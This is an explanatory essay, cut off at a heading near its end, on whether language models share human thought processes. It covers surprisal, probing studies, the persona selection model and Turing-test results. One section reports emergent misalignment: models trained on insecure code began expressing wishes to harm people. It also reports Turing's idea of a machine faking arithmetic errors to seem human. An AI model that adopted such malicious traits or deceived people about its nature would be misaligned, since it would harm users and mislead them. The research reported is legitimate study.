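# Whether language models that mimic human communication capture any of the brain's thought processes

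## What it would mean for a language model to share a thought process with a brain

Large language models are computer programs trained on enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, to predict which word or part of a word comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their output now resembles human writing so closely that psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether the models have also learned something of how people think. Some hold that a program could hardly predict human writing this well otherwise. Others hold that it learns only the outward form of communication. Whether a model has experiences is a separate question from whether it thinks or understands.

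Deciding whether a model shares a thought process with a brain requires knowing what goes on inside the model and what would count as sharing.

### How a language model works

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it doesn't always split words where a reader would. For example, Pythia, a family of open research models, splits "Nine" into "N" and "ine" (Shah and Varma, 2025, *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers. In a Transformer, the network design behind current language models, that list passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, does further arithmetic and outputs a new list. Researchers call these lists activations. The model uses the last one to compute a probability for every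 token in its vocabulary.

During training, a program compares this forecast with the token that really came next. It measures the miss as surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token, given the text before it)

Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", and the model gives "are" a probability of 1/2 and "is" a probability of 1/8. The surprisal is 1 bit if "are" comes next and 3 bits if "is" does. The probabilities of successive words multiply, so their surprisals add. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reports that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, or 49 bits of surprisal. "The ancient crustaceans expired" has about 55 bits. The grammatical sentence is therefore about 64 times less probable than the ungrammatical string, because its words are rarer. Low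 surprisal doesn't show that a string is grammatical, let alone that it makes sense.

After each comparison, the training program adjusts the model's internal settings (a large model has billions) to make the right token slightly more probable in that context. Repeating this over a vast body of text, which is called pre-training, lowers the average surprisal without anyone programming in the rules of English or a list of capital cities.

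In post-training, developers further train the model on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on success at tasks that a program can check. This turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also complicates comparison with people, because a human-like habit in a commercial model could come from pretraining or post-training. Shah and Varma complain that companies disclose too little about their tuning for outsiders to tell why it works.

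Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become part of the input for the tokens that follow. In the usual design, every token passes through the same number of layers, whether the problem is 2 × 3 or 47 × 36, so writing out steps lets a model do more computation on a harder problem. Researchers have to test whether the written steps match the computation in the layers.

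None of this settles what the layers do, because a model trained to predict the next token could do so in many ways. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this training with evolution. Selection for reproduction shaped the human brain, yet a person doing a math problem isn't thinking about reproduction. The essay also cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts the next line break in a page of text. The researchers found that Claude tracks quantities such as its place in the line with helical curves in a six-dimensional space. You would not guess this from the phrase "next-token predictor", but you would not guess it from watching a typist either, so the example doesn't show that Claude does the task the way a person does.

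### Levels of likeness

Two systems can be alike in what they do, how they do it, or their physical workings. David Marr, who studied vision, called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels of explanation. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called them semantic, syntactic and physical (McClamrock, 1991, *Marr's Three Levels*). Two systems match at the computational level if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, at the algorithmic level if they use the same representations and steps, and at the implementational level if they have the same machinery.

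Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, sorts questions about a calculator in this way. The electrical and mechanical parts explain why the printing is faint. The procedure explains why the logarithm of a large number takes longer than that of a small one, even though large numbers add as quickly as small ones. The size of the registers in which the machine stores numbers explains why the last digit is sometimes off by one, and this explanation falls somewhere between procedure and hardware. McClamrock thinks the threefold division is misleading as well as promising, and the rounding error does not fit neatly into it. The division is still good enough for comparing models with brains, as long as nobody expects sharp borders.

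The question about thought processes belongs to the middle level, between outputs and hardware. Matching outputs are not enough to show a shared process. As Pylyshyn points out, computers get the same sums as schoolchildren by using binary operations that no schoolchild learns. Matching outputs are even weaker evidence for language models, because pre-training pushes their output towards what people wrote. Requiring the hardware to match would rule out a shared process from the start, since chips are not neurons.

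Pylyshyn calls the two standards weak and strong equivalence. Weakly equivalent systems produce the same outputs. Strongly equivalent systems also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations, as Dawson (2022) explains in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*. The last condition is strict, and it seems doubtful that any language model fully meets it.

Some researchers don't think a shared process is worth looking for. Shah and Varma hold that prediction matters more than explanation here, so if a model's pattern of performance matches people's, psychologists may use it to forecast what people will do. That is reasonable for forecasting, but sceptics make an objection that Futrell and Mahowald report without endorsing. Ptolemy's astronomy could fit any planetary path by adding circles upon circles, so its good fit was no evidence of why planets move. If neural networks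 can approximate any pattern, their fit to human language may be just as uninformative. Only evidence about the steps of the process can answer this objection.

### Two ways to multiply

You can multiply 47 by 36 in more than one way. With the column method, you work out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 3 = 141, shift the 141 one place to the left so that it stands for 1,410, and add the rows. With repeated addition, you start from zero and add 47 thirty-six times. Both methods give 1,692, so you can't tell them apart by their answers alone.

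If the multiplier changes from 36 to 72, the column method still needs four single-digit products, while repeated addition needs twice as many additions. For two numbers of *n* digits each, the column method takes about *n*² single-digit products, whereas the number of additions grows roughly tenfold with each digit added to the multiplier. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, bases a test on this kind of difference. The test identifies a procedure by how its running time changes with the input, because the total time depends on the machine. Even on a very fast chip, repeated addition would take about twice as long for 72 as for 36. Pylyshyn also warns that a program that merely output a plausible response time with each answer would fit the data on people without explaining them.

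The two methods also produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 4 from 7 × 6 = 42 gets 242 for the first row and 1,652 for the answer. Someone who loses count and stops one addition early gets 1,645. The errors are about the same size, but 1,645 is short by exactly 47, which points to a missing addition. Psychologists have used such mistakes to work out how children subtract. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 45 to 52 − 17. Pylyshyn describes research that used a large set of detailed rules like this one to explain what had looked like random, silly mistakes, without timing or interviews.

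The two methods can also be compared by disturbing them. An observer who could see every number that each method produces along the way would find 141 and 282 in both. In the column method they are the two rows, and in repeated addition they are the running totals after three and six additions. Finding a number inside a system therefore doesn't show what the system uses it for, but changing the number does. If the 141 is changed to 151 and the calculation continues, the column method gives 1,792, because that row counts tens, while repeated addition gives 1,702. Erasing the memory that 7 × 6 is 42 would break the column method but would not affect repeated addition.

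Researchers who compare language models with people look for differences in which problems are harder, what the wrong answers look like, and how the output changes when someone alters an activation.

The human process varies more than the example suggests. Rickard and Bourne (1996) note that skilled adults typically recall a product like 3 × 6 from memory instead of calculating it. A child may need several steps to do what these adults do in one, and Pylyshyn allows that long practice can fuse a slow sequence into a single fast operation. A model might therefore match a skilled adult's process but not a child's.

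Timing has another weakness as evidence, as a well-known experiment on mental images shows. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, focus on one place in their image of it, and press a button when they arrived at another. They took longer when the places were farther apart, which suggested that mental images have something like spatial extent. Liam Bannon repeated the experiment and got the same result. But when he asked only for the compass bearing of the second place from the first, the effect of distance disappeared, as Dawson recounts. People had apparently been acting out a journey because they knew that journeys take time. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about how people behave, so a human-like pattern in its answers may also come from such knowledge.

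It is also unclear what to time in a model. If every token passes through the same number of layers, processing time is a poor measure of difficulty, so researchers use substitutes such as surprisal. Shah and Varma call the assumption that connects such a measure to human behaviour a linking hypothesis, and they warn that the connection is often indirect.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises a more radical objection, that neither processing times nor verbal reports can decide between rival procedures unless the kinds of state in the procedure correspond to kinds of state in the brain. Mental procedures would then have to be studied together with the brain. Pylyshyn is less strict, conceding that reaction time is an indirect and fallible sign but relying on agreement between different methods. Even if the full objection is too strong, it gives a reason to use brain recordings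 as evidence alongside behaviour.

### Concepts, steps and understanding

The question "Do language models think like us?" has at least three meanings, and people often shift between them. One is whether models contain concepts, so that some pattern in the activations stands for dogs, for example, across many wordings, and the model uses that pattern to produce its output. Another is whether models work on such contents by steps like ours. A third is whether they understand what they read and write. The answers can differ, as they do for a calculator. It has an internal code for 47, but it operates on that code by steps unlike a schoolchild's, and few people would credit it with understanding numbers.

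Astral Codex Ten argues that language models have concepts, because learning to predict builds a model of the world inside the network. Critics who call the models "stochastic parrots" see only word statistics there.

On steps, the same essay holds that people and models look much alike at the level of ordinary problem-solving. Noam Chomsky and others whom Futrell and Mahowald cite reply that models have no bearing on human language, because their design is so different and they are trained on so much more text than a person encounters. *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?* makes a more practical criticism. It judges many popular models cognitively implausible, and asks for models that learn by a plausible mechanism from no more text than a person could encounter in a lifetime. Those are sensible conditions on a theory of how people learn, but they bear less directly on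 steps, because the same steps can be acquired in different ways. A child can learn the column method at school, and an engineer can build it into a chip.

Futrell and Mahowald cite Steven Piantadosi, among others, for the view that large neural networks understand language at a human level. Critics who call the models parrots deny that fluent text involves any understanding. Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They think models learn real linguistic structure and can inform the study of the mind, but are not a complete theory of language.

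Whether a language model goes through the same steps as a brain may not have a yes-or-no answer. In their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon analysed a recording of a man thinking aloud as he solved DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. They charted his progress as 238 states of knowledge and wrote a program of 14 rules to reproduce it. By Dawson's account, the program matched about 80 per cent of the chart. It modelled one person solving one puzzle and could do nothing else he could do. A language model could likewise recall a multiplication fact much as people do but plan a journey quite differently.

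## Whether predicting human text requires modelling the writer's mind

People who credit language models with something like human thought often start from the training task. Spelled out, their argument runs:

1. People's thoughts cause the words they write.
2. To predict an effect well, a predictor has to exploit its causes.
3. Pre-training rewards good prediction.
4. So models come to represent people's thoughts.

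Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, said in a much-quoted March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He believed that people behave as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a model could deduce all of these from next-token prediction.

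Some defenders go further and call text a literal encoding of thought, since every word went through somebody's mind before it was written. They grant that the encoding is incomplete but argue that enough data can fill in the gaps, as you can reconstruct a picture from a fraction of its pixels. That comparison seems too generous, because a missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, whereas quite different trains of thought can produce the same sentence. A writer who spends an hour choosing between two openings leaves only one of them on the page. Some text also depends on much more than its author's thinking, such as the results section of a scientific paper, which reports how an experiment turned out.

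Writers' thoughts cause a great deal of text, and pre-training rewards predicting text well. But it is uncertain whether a language model has to model those thoughts to predict well.

### Anna's keys

Suppose a story begins, "Anna leaves her keys in the drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves them to the basket. Anna comes home and looks in the ..."

A predictor that registers both containers but not who saw what might give "drawer" and "basket" 50 per cent each. A predictor that allows for Anna's mistaken belief might give "drawer" 95 per cent. With natural logarithms, surprisal comes out in nats instead of bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats), and the two predictors compare as follows if the next word is "drawer":

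−ln 0.50 = 0.69 nats

−ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats

If the story goes on with "basket", perhaps because its author forgot that Anna was out, the second predictor's confidence in "drawer" gives it a surprisal of −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats. But if "drawer" is right in 95 such stories out of 100, its average surprisal is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20 nats, still far below 0.69. Training pushes a model towards whatever computation lowers its average surprisal in this way.

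This argument is weakened by the fact that a much simpler rule, picking the container mentioned first in stories of this shape, improves the model's predictions by exactly the same amount. The rule doesn't involve Anna or her beliefs. Training depends only on the probability the model gave to the next word, so it reinforces the rule just as much as it reinforces working out what Anna believes.

The crude rule gives the wrong answer if the story opens by mentioning a basket beside the door, or if Ben texts Anna to say what he has done, while a record of what Anna knows still gives the right one. (Psychologists call stories like these false-belief tests, and researchers have put many of them to models.) A model could learn an extra rule for every variation, but the list would soon get long, and keeping track of what each character has seen would cover more stories with a simpler mechanism.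 Training therefore favours modelling minds, but how strongly depends on how often such stories appear. Pre-training averages over all tokens, so if one token in a million depends on a false belief, the saving of half a nat lowers the average surprisal by only half a millionth of a nat. This argument gives researchers a reason to look for representations of belief inside models, but doesn't show that models have them.

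### Writers as hidden causes

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, turned the intuition into something testable. He describes writing as a chain of causes. A writer has beliefs *B* about the world and desires *D* about how it should be. These lead to an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*:

(B, D) ~ p(beliefs, desires)

I ~ p(intention | B, D)

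U ~ p(utterance | I)

Andreas claims that models trained only on text sometimes form rough, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what a model writes much as a writer's own state of mind affects what she writes. His example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone has written this, so a plausible continuation requires some idea of what else someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe.

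Andreas first tried the idea on an encyclopedia for an invented world. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions from a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network (an older design than the Transformer) on 10,000 of these articles. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that extracts specific information from a network's activations. The probe identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time from the activations at the fifth token. If each token is one proposition and the two sets don't overlap, no reader could do much better, because an O-type author will open with five propositions from the same set one time in 16.

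The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting activations to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time. Researchers call a deliberate change to an activation an intervention.

Andreas reports a similar finding on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted good or bad ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. Forcing the unit to its highest or lowest value set the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

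These representations affect the model's output, but they capture very little about the writer. In the encyclopedia experiment, an author's "mind" is one of three labels, and a unit that counted approving and disapproving words would partly succeed on the reviews. Neither experiment involves the steps by which a person forms an opinion. Andreas doesn't claim that models are human-like in general. He compares their beliefs to those of software that plans a robot's movements, and he thinks a model as a whole has no beliefs about most things because it learned from writers who disagree. The inference of a writer's mind failed badly in one of his samples. Given the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", a version of GPT-3 added that she always made it for the narrator in childhood. That model is long out of date, but the contradiction shows that fluent prose doesn't guarantee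 that a model has inferred a coherent author.

### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, agrees that predicting text means modelling what caused it, but he draws almost the opposite conclusion about human likeness. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text is a different task from producing it. A person asked for random words may say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without effort, but giving "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent after the first three words would take a mind far beyond any that exists. Similarly, someone who posts a list of large numbers with their prime factors only had to multiply the primes, whereas a predictor that reads the product first has to factor it.

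A model in training has to predict which mistakes people will make, but it doesn't have to make mistakes the way they do. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows you well enough to imitate your mistakes without being as error-prone as you are. He thinks it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way humans do, because their training task is different from being a human, and harder.

A similar question arises for a network trained only on log files, the records that computer programs print as they run. The network might reconstruct each program and step through it, or it might store many typical logs and interpolate between them. The second method seems likelier for a Transformer. Even a network that did reconstruct the program wouldn't have to run it as a computer does. A programmer can work out in her head what ten lines of Python will print without first translating them into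 machine code.

Suppose that aliens trained a Transformer on their own internet. It might think like an alien, or it might think like our models but about different subjects. People who expect the second outcome probably suspect that a network's design and training determine how it computes, while the text mostly determines what it computes about. Nobody can run this experiment, and the intuition could be wrong. But the example shows a gap in the argument from prediction. Good prediction establishes only weak equivalence, meaning that the model's outputs match the writer's. We would need a further reason to conclude that the model produces them through the same steps.

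Yudkowsky's conclusion also has a gap, because we can learn little about what a system does at its current level from how hard its task is to do perfectly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's post with the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program can win a third of its games by choosing moves at random. Perfect prediction of human text may well require an inhuman mind, but no existing model is close to predicting it perfectly.

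Astral Codex Ten notes that according to predictive coding, a well-known theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If that is right, training a system to predict doesn't by itself make it unlike a brain.

Christiano shares Yudkowsky's expectation that models will think in ways very unlike people, but he also asks whether a model does its best thinking *in order to* forecast people's words or *by* forecasting them. His test compares two ways of having a model predict the outcome of a news story. The model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict the words of a person thinking the story through step by step and use that person's conclusion. If the second forecast is better, the model has learned useful steps from human writing, and those steps lead it to right answers for the same reason that they work for people. In 2023 Christiano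 thought that each way beat the other in some respects, because models have absorbed a lot of knowledge about news that nobody has written down.

The success of chains of thought seems to support the "via" reading, though the extra computation they allow could help even if the content of the steps didn't matter. A fairer test would compare them with irrelevant text of the same length. Even then, human-sounding steps would not show what the model's layers did to produce each word.

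Another reply to the post focuses on limited resources. No predictor can model everything, so it will use whatever method gives the most accuracy for the least computation, which can push it either towards human methods or away from them. For the child who answers 45 to 52 − 17, the most efficient way to predict her homework is to apply her smaller-from-larger rule, so the predictor copies her process. But her careless slips follow no rule, and predicting them would require impractically detailed knowledge of her, so it is more efficient to spread a little probability over the wrong answers. On this account, models should reproduce human processes where these are regular, leave many traces in text and suit a Transformer's architecture. I doubt that the argument from prediction alone can identify those processes.

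### What a network learned about a simple source

Researchers can't check a model's representation of the hidden cause of real text, because nobody knows exactly what that cause was. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by training small Transformers on artificial sequences whose source they knew completely.

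Their sources were hidden Markov models, which move between a few internal states according to fixed probabilities and print a symbol at each move. One simple example prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. Its three states are called Zero, One and Random here, after what each prints next. An observer who starts watching partway through has to work out the state from the symbols alone. The table gives the probabilities a perfect observer would assign.

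| Symbols seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the symbol after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Shai and colleagues call each set of three probabilities a belief state. The observer updates it after every symbol *x* by Bayes' rule:

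η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / P(x)

Here η is the row of probabilities before the symbol, T⁽ˣ⁾ is a grid with the chance of each transition between states while printing *x*, and P(x) is the probability the observer gave *x*. Dividing by P(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Three rows of the table give the same even odds for the next symbol but different odds for the symbol after it. A predictor that kept only its next-symbol forecast would lose information it needs one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected networks to represent the whole belief state, even though training scores them on one symbol at a time.

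Shai and colleagues also tested this on harder sources, including one with three states and three symbols whose belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. They used linear regression to find the plane in the network's 64-dimensional activations that best matched these points, and the fractal appeared there. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to a dot, so the fractal wasn't just an artefact of the regression.

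Another source produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether the first two differed. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-symbol forecast, so the experiment could test whether the network represented the belief states or only the forecasts. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in the next-symbol forecast much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore learned more about the source than predicting the next symbol required.

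However, the network worked differently from its source, a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is always in one definite state and produces symbols from it, while the network reads the symbols and assigns a probability to each state. Similarly, the writer of the story about Anna decided where Anna would look, and a model that reads the story can only assign probabilities to what the writer decided. A perfect predictor of a novelist would need to represent how likely she was to be ironic in a given sentence, but it would not need to choose words the way she does.

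The theory also implies a limit on what any predictor can learn. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce sequences with exactly the same statistics, so no amount of data would show which one was the source. According to Shai and colleagues, a network should settle on the smallest description that fits. If two mental processes always led to the same writing, nothing in that writing would lead a model trained on it to adopt one process over the other.

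Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five states, which are far simpler than human language, and they did not test whether the networks use the belief states to do the updating. They also mention a hand-built Transformer that solves the random-bits task perfectly without representing belief states in this linear form. So training tends to produce this representation, but the task doesn't require it.

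*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fills part of the gap. Balcells and colleagues gave six ordinary language models sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, with no further training. After thousands of letters, linear probes could read the belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the relevant part of an activation with an unrelated belief state, the predictions got much worse. Yet the models' predictions were often no more accurate than those of a predictor that uses only the last few letters, and the researchers accept that a simple rule about recent letters could do as well. The evidence therefore comes from the probes and interventions, because accuracy alone wouldn't rule out a shortcut like "pick the first container".

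*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that Shai and colleagues used strings of random letters, not English. A hidden process determined their entire toy language, whereas in ordinary prose a hidden cause such as the writer's mood is only one influence among many.

### Characters in a story

Anthropic researchers have extended Andreas's idea from authors to chatbots. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. The hypothesis, which they don't claim is new, is meant to explain why a model trained to be helpful can also sound exasperated.

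*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents, so a predictor that infers them early will better predict the rest of that speaker's text.

Some of the best evidence comes from side effects of training. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code, without the user asking for it, found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Writing insecure code doesn't require such a wish, but a person who slips security holes into someone else's program is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect went away. Marks and colleagues compare training on these explicit requests to a child playing a bully in a school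 play, who learns to act without learning to bully.

Inspecting the models also supports this. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a pattern of activation that strongly controlled this kind of bad behaviour also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes read emotion from models just as well before post-training as after it, which suggests that the models learned to represent emotion from human writing. Some of what models take from humans is also visible in their behaviour. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

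Other behaviour fits the hypothesis less well. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then yes when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model's limited ability to portray the character, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a scientist character state it wrongly. That may well be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because behaviour that isn't human-like can be explained as a poor portrayal instead of counting against it.

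Claude Sonnet 4.5 has also shown a bias that a pure predictor of text would not. Marks and colleagues gave it a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a pleasant probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, the coin came up heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. The version from before post-training typically stayed close to even odds. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's preferences had influenced the model's writing generally or the model had acquired preferences of its own.

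If the persona hypothesis is broadly correct, it would explain why human traits help people forecast what a chatbot will do, and it would mean that models represent such traits. We could infer much less about the processes models use. Marks and colleagues write that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding the algorithm for multiplying long numbers. The continuation does have to follow the written method, but the model's layers could compute each digit in some other way. Similarly, a novelist who can't calculate ten moves ahead can write a convincing chess champion, as long as the story never shows the board.

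### When training rewards success

The argument so far applies to pre-training, where the goal is to match what people wrote. Post-training on task success replaces that goal. A model working on a maths problem is now rewarded when a program accepts its answer, whether or not any person would have reached it that way. Giving a high probability to the child's 45 could lower the surprisal in pre-training, but in post-training 45 is a wrong answer. The reward now favours a representation of how people think only where human methods happen to work.

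Training of this kind can produce competence that doesn't depend on a model of humans. Marks and colleagues point to game-playing networks that started from random settings and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. But a language model starts this training with machinery for simulating people who pursue goals. Adapting that machinery is probably easier than building something new, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

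It is unclear how many new mechanisms post-training adds. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, but another in which small models seem to have learned to solve chess puzzles from scratch. In a comparison of models before and after post-training, fewer than 1 per cent of the identified features were new. Developers expanded post-training considerably during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find the persona model any less useful by the end of the year. They expect that much more post-training could change this.

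The first step of the argument has also weakened, because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, whose immediate cause is not a person's thought. According to a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the question of what a model would learn purely from predicting human text had become academic by 2024.

Sutskever, too, sounded more guarded in a later interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This doesn't contradict what he said in 2023, since a model could infer a good deal about people's thoughts and still learn less from each example than they do. But someone who has really learned the column method can use it on numbers she has never seen, so poor generalization weakens the hope that good enough prediction would produce human thinking as well as human text.

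## What imitation can and cannot prove about understanding

Pre-training rewards a model for matching human text, so an obvious test is whether people can tell its writing from a person's. Alan Turing proposed a similar test in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He found the question "Can machines think?" too vague and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

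*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figures people often quote as the Turing test's pass mark, five minutes of questioning and a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification, come from Turing's separate prediction about what computers would be able to do by around the year 2000.

One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. You get that answer if you forget to carry the 1 into the hundreds column. Turing also says that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to confuse the interrogator. A machine's mistakes are therefore weaker evidence of how it works when it is designed to seem human.

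Turing's test requires only weak equivalence, so a machine can pass without working as people do. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but replied that we needn't worry about it if a machine does in fact play the imitation game well.

### Who passes, and how

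Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe a controlled version of the game that they ran with students and again with paid online participants. They first released the results in 2025. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. Jones and Bergen gave some models a persona prompt with instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

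When the models were prompted to adopt a persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model tested without a persona, 21 per cent of the time, and ELIZA 23 per cent of the time. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, spots keywords and turns the user's sentence around, so it can answer "I am tired" with "How long have you been tired?"

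Jones and Bergen had earlier run simpler tests, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). In each, the interrogator talked to a single partner and judged whether it was human.

| Results first released | Partners per interrogator | ELIZA judged human | Best model judged human | People judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
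| 2023 | one | 22% | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 66% |
| 2024 | one | 22% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
| 2025 | two | 23% | 73% (GPT-4.5) | 27%, when paired with GPT-4.5 |

When an interrogator talks to only one partner, what counts as passing the Turing test is debatable. Jones and Bergen called it a pass when interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, although interrogators still recognised real people more often. In the version with two partners, the interrogator has to choose which one is human, so random guessing would pick the machine 50 per cent of the time. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time.

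It is less clear what the models were good at. In the 2023 test, interrogators based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35 per cent) and social and emotional traits (27 per cent). Some thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI and took it for an uncooperative person. A machine can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of ways to compare brains with artificial networks, notes that ChatGPT may seem inhuman because it replies too quickly and makes too few spelling mistakes.

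The effect of the persona prompt is the best clue to whether imitation shows understanding. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 per cent, though the network had the same knowledge of the world either way. Playing a shy young person might take some social understanding, but ELIZA has none and still convinced nearly a quarter of its interrogators that it was human.

A harder test would help somewhat. Turing imagined an interrogator who asks for a sonnet and sets a chess problem, which is more demanding than five minutes of small talk. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests that went beyond conversation to tasks such as word association, image captioning and estimating colours. But some philosophers argue that even a perfect score on every test would not establish understanding.

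### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, published the best-known of these arguments in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape in the rule book to find which ones to pass back, and the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. The story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle passes back the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger.

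His argument goes:

1. A computer program manipulates symbols by their form alone.
2. Understanding a language requires knowing what its symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give anyone that knowledge, as the man in the room shows.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The main objection to Searle's argument, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stock of symbols. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system, just as a person understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

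That answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. His opponents deny this. The memorised system could discuss the hamburger in Chinese while Searle, asked about it in English, would have no idea. On their view, his head would hold two sets of abilities with hardly any connection between them, and Searle could report on only one of them.

The story also leads us to picture a man with a few baskets of cards. A Transformer with 100 billion internal settings performs very roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first token of his answer. Working faster wouldn't create understanding, but an intuition about a man sorting cards may not be a good guide to a process that large.

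Searle meant his Chinese room argument to apply to every program, including one that simulates each firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. If he is right, a model could share our thought processes and still understand nothing. The argument therefore can't help decide whether any model does share them.

### Block's machine

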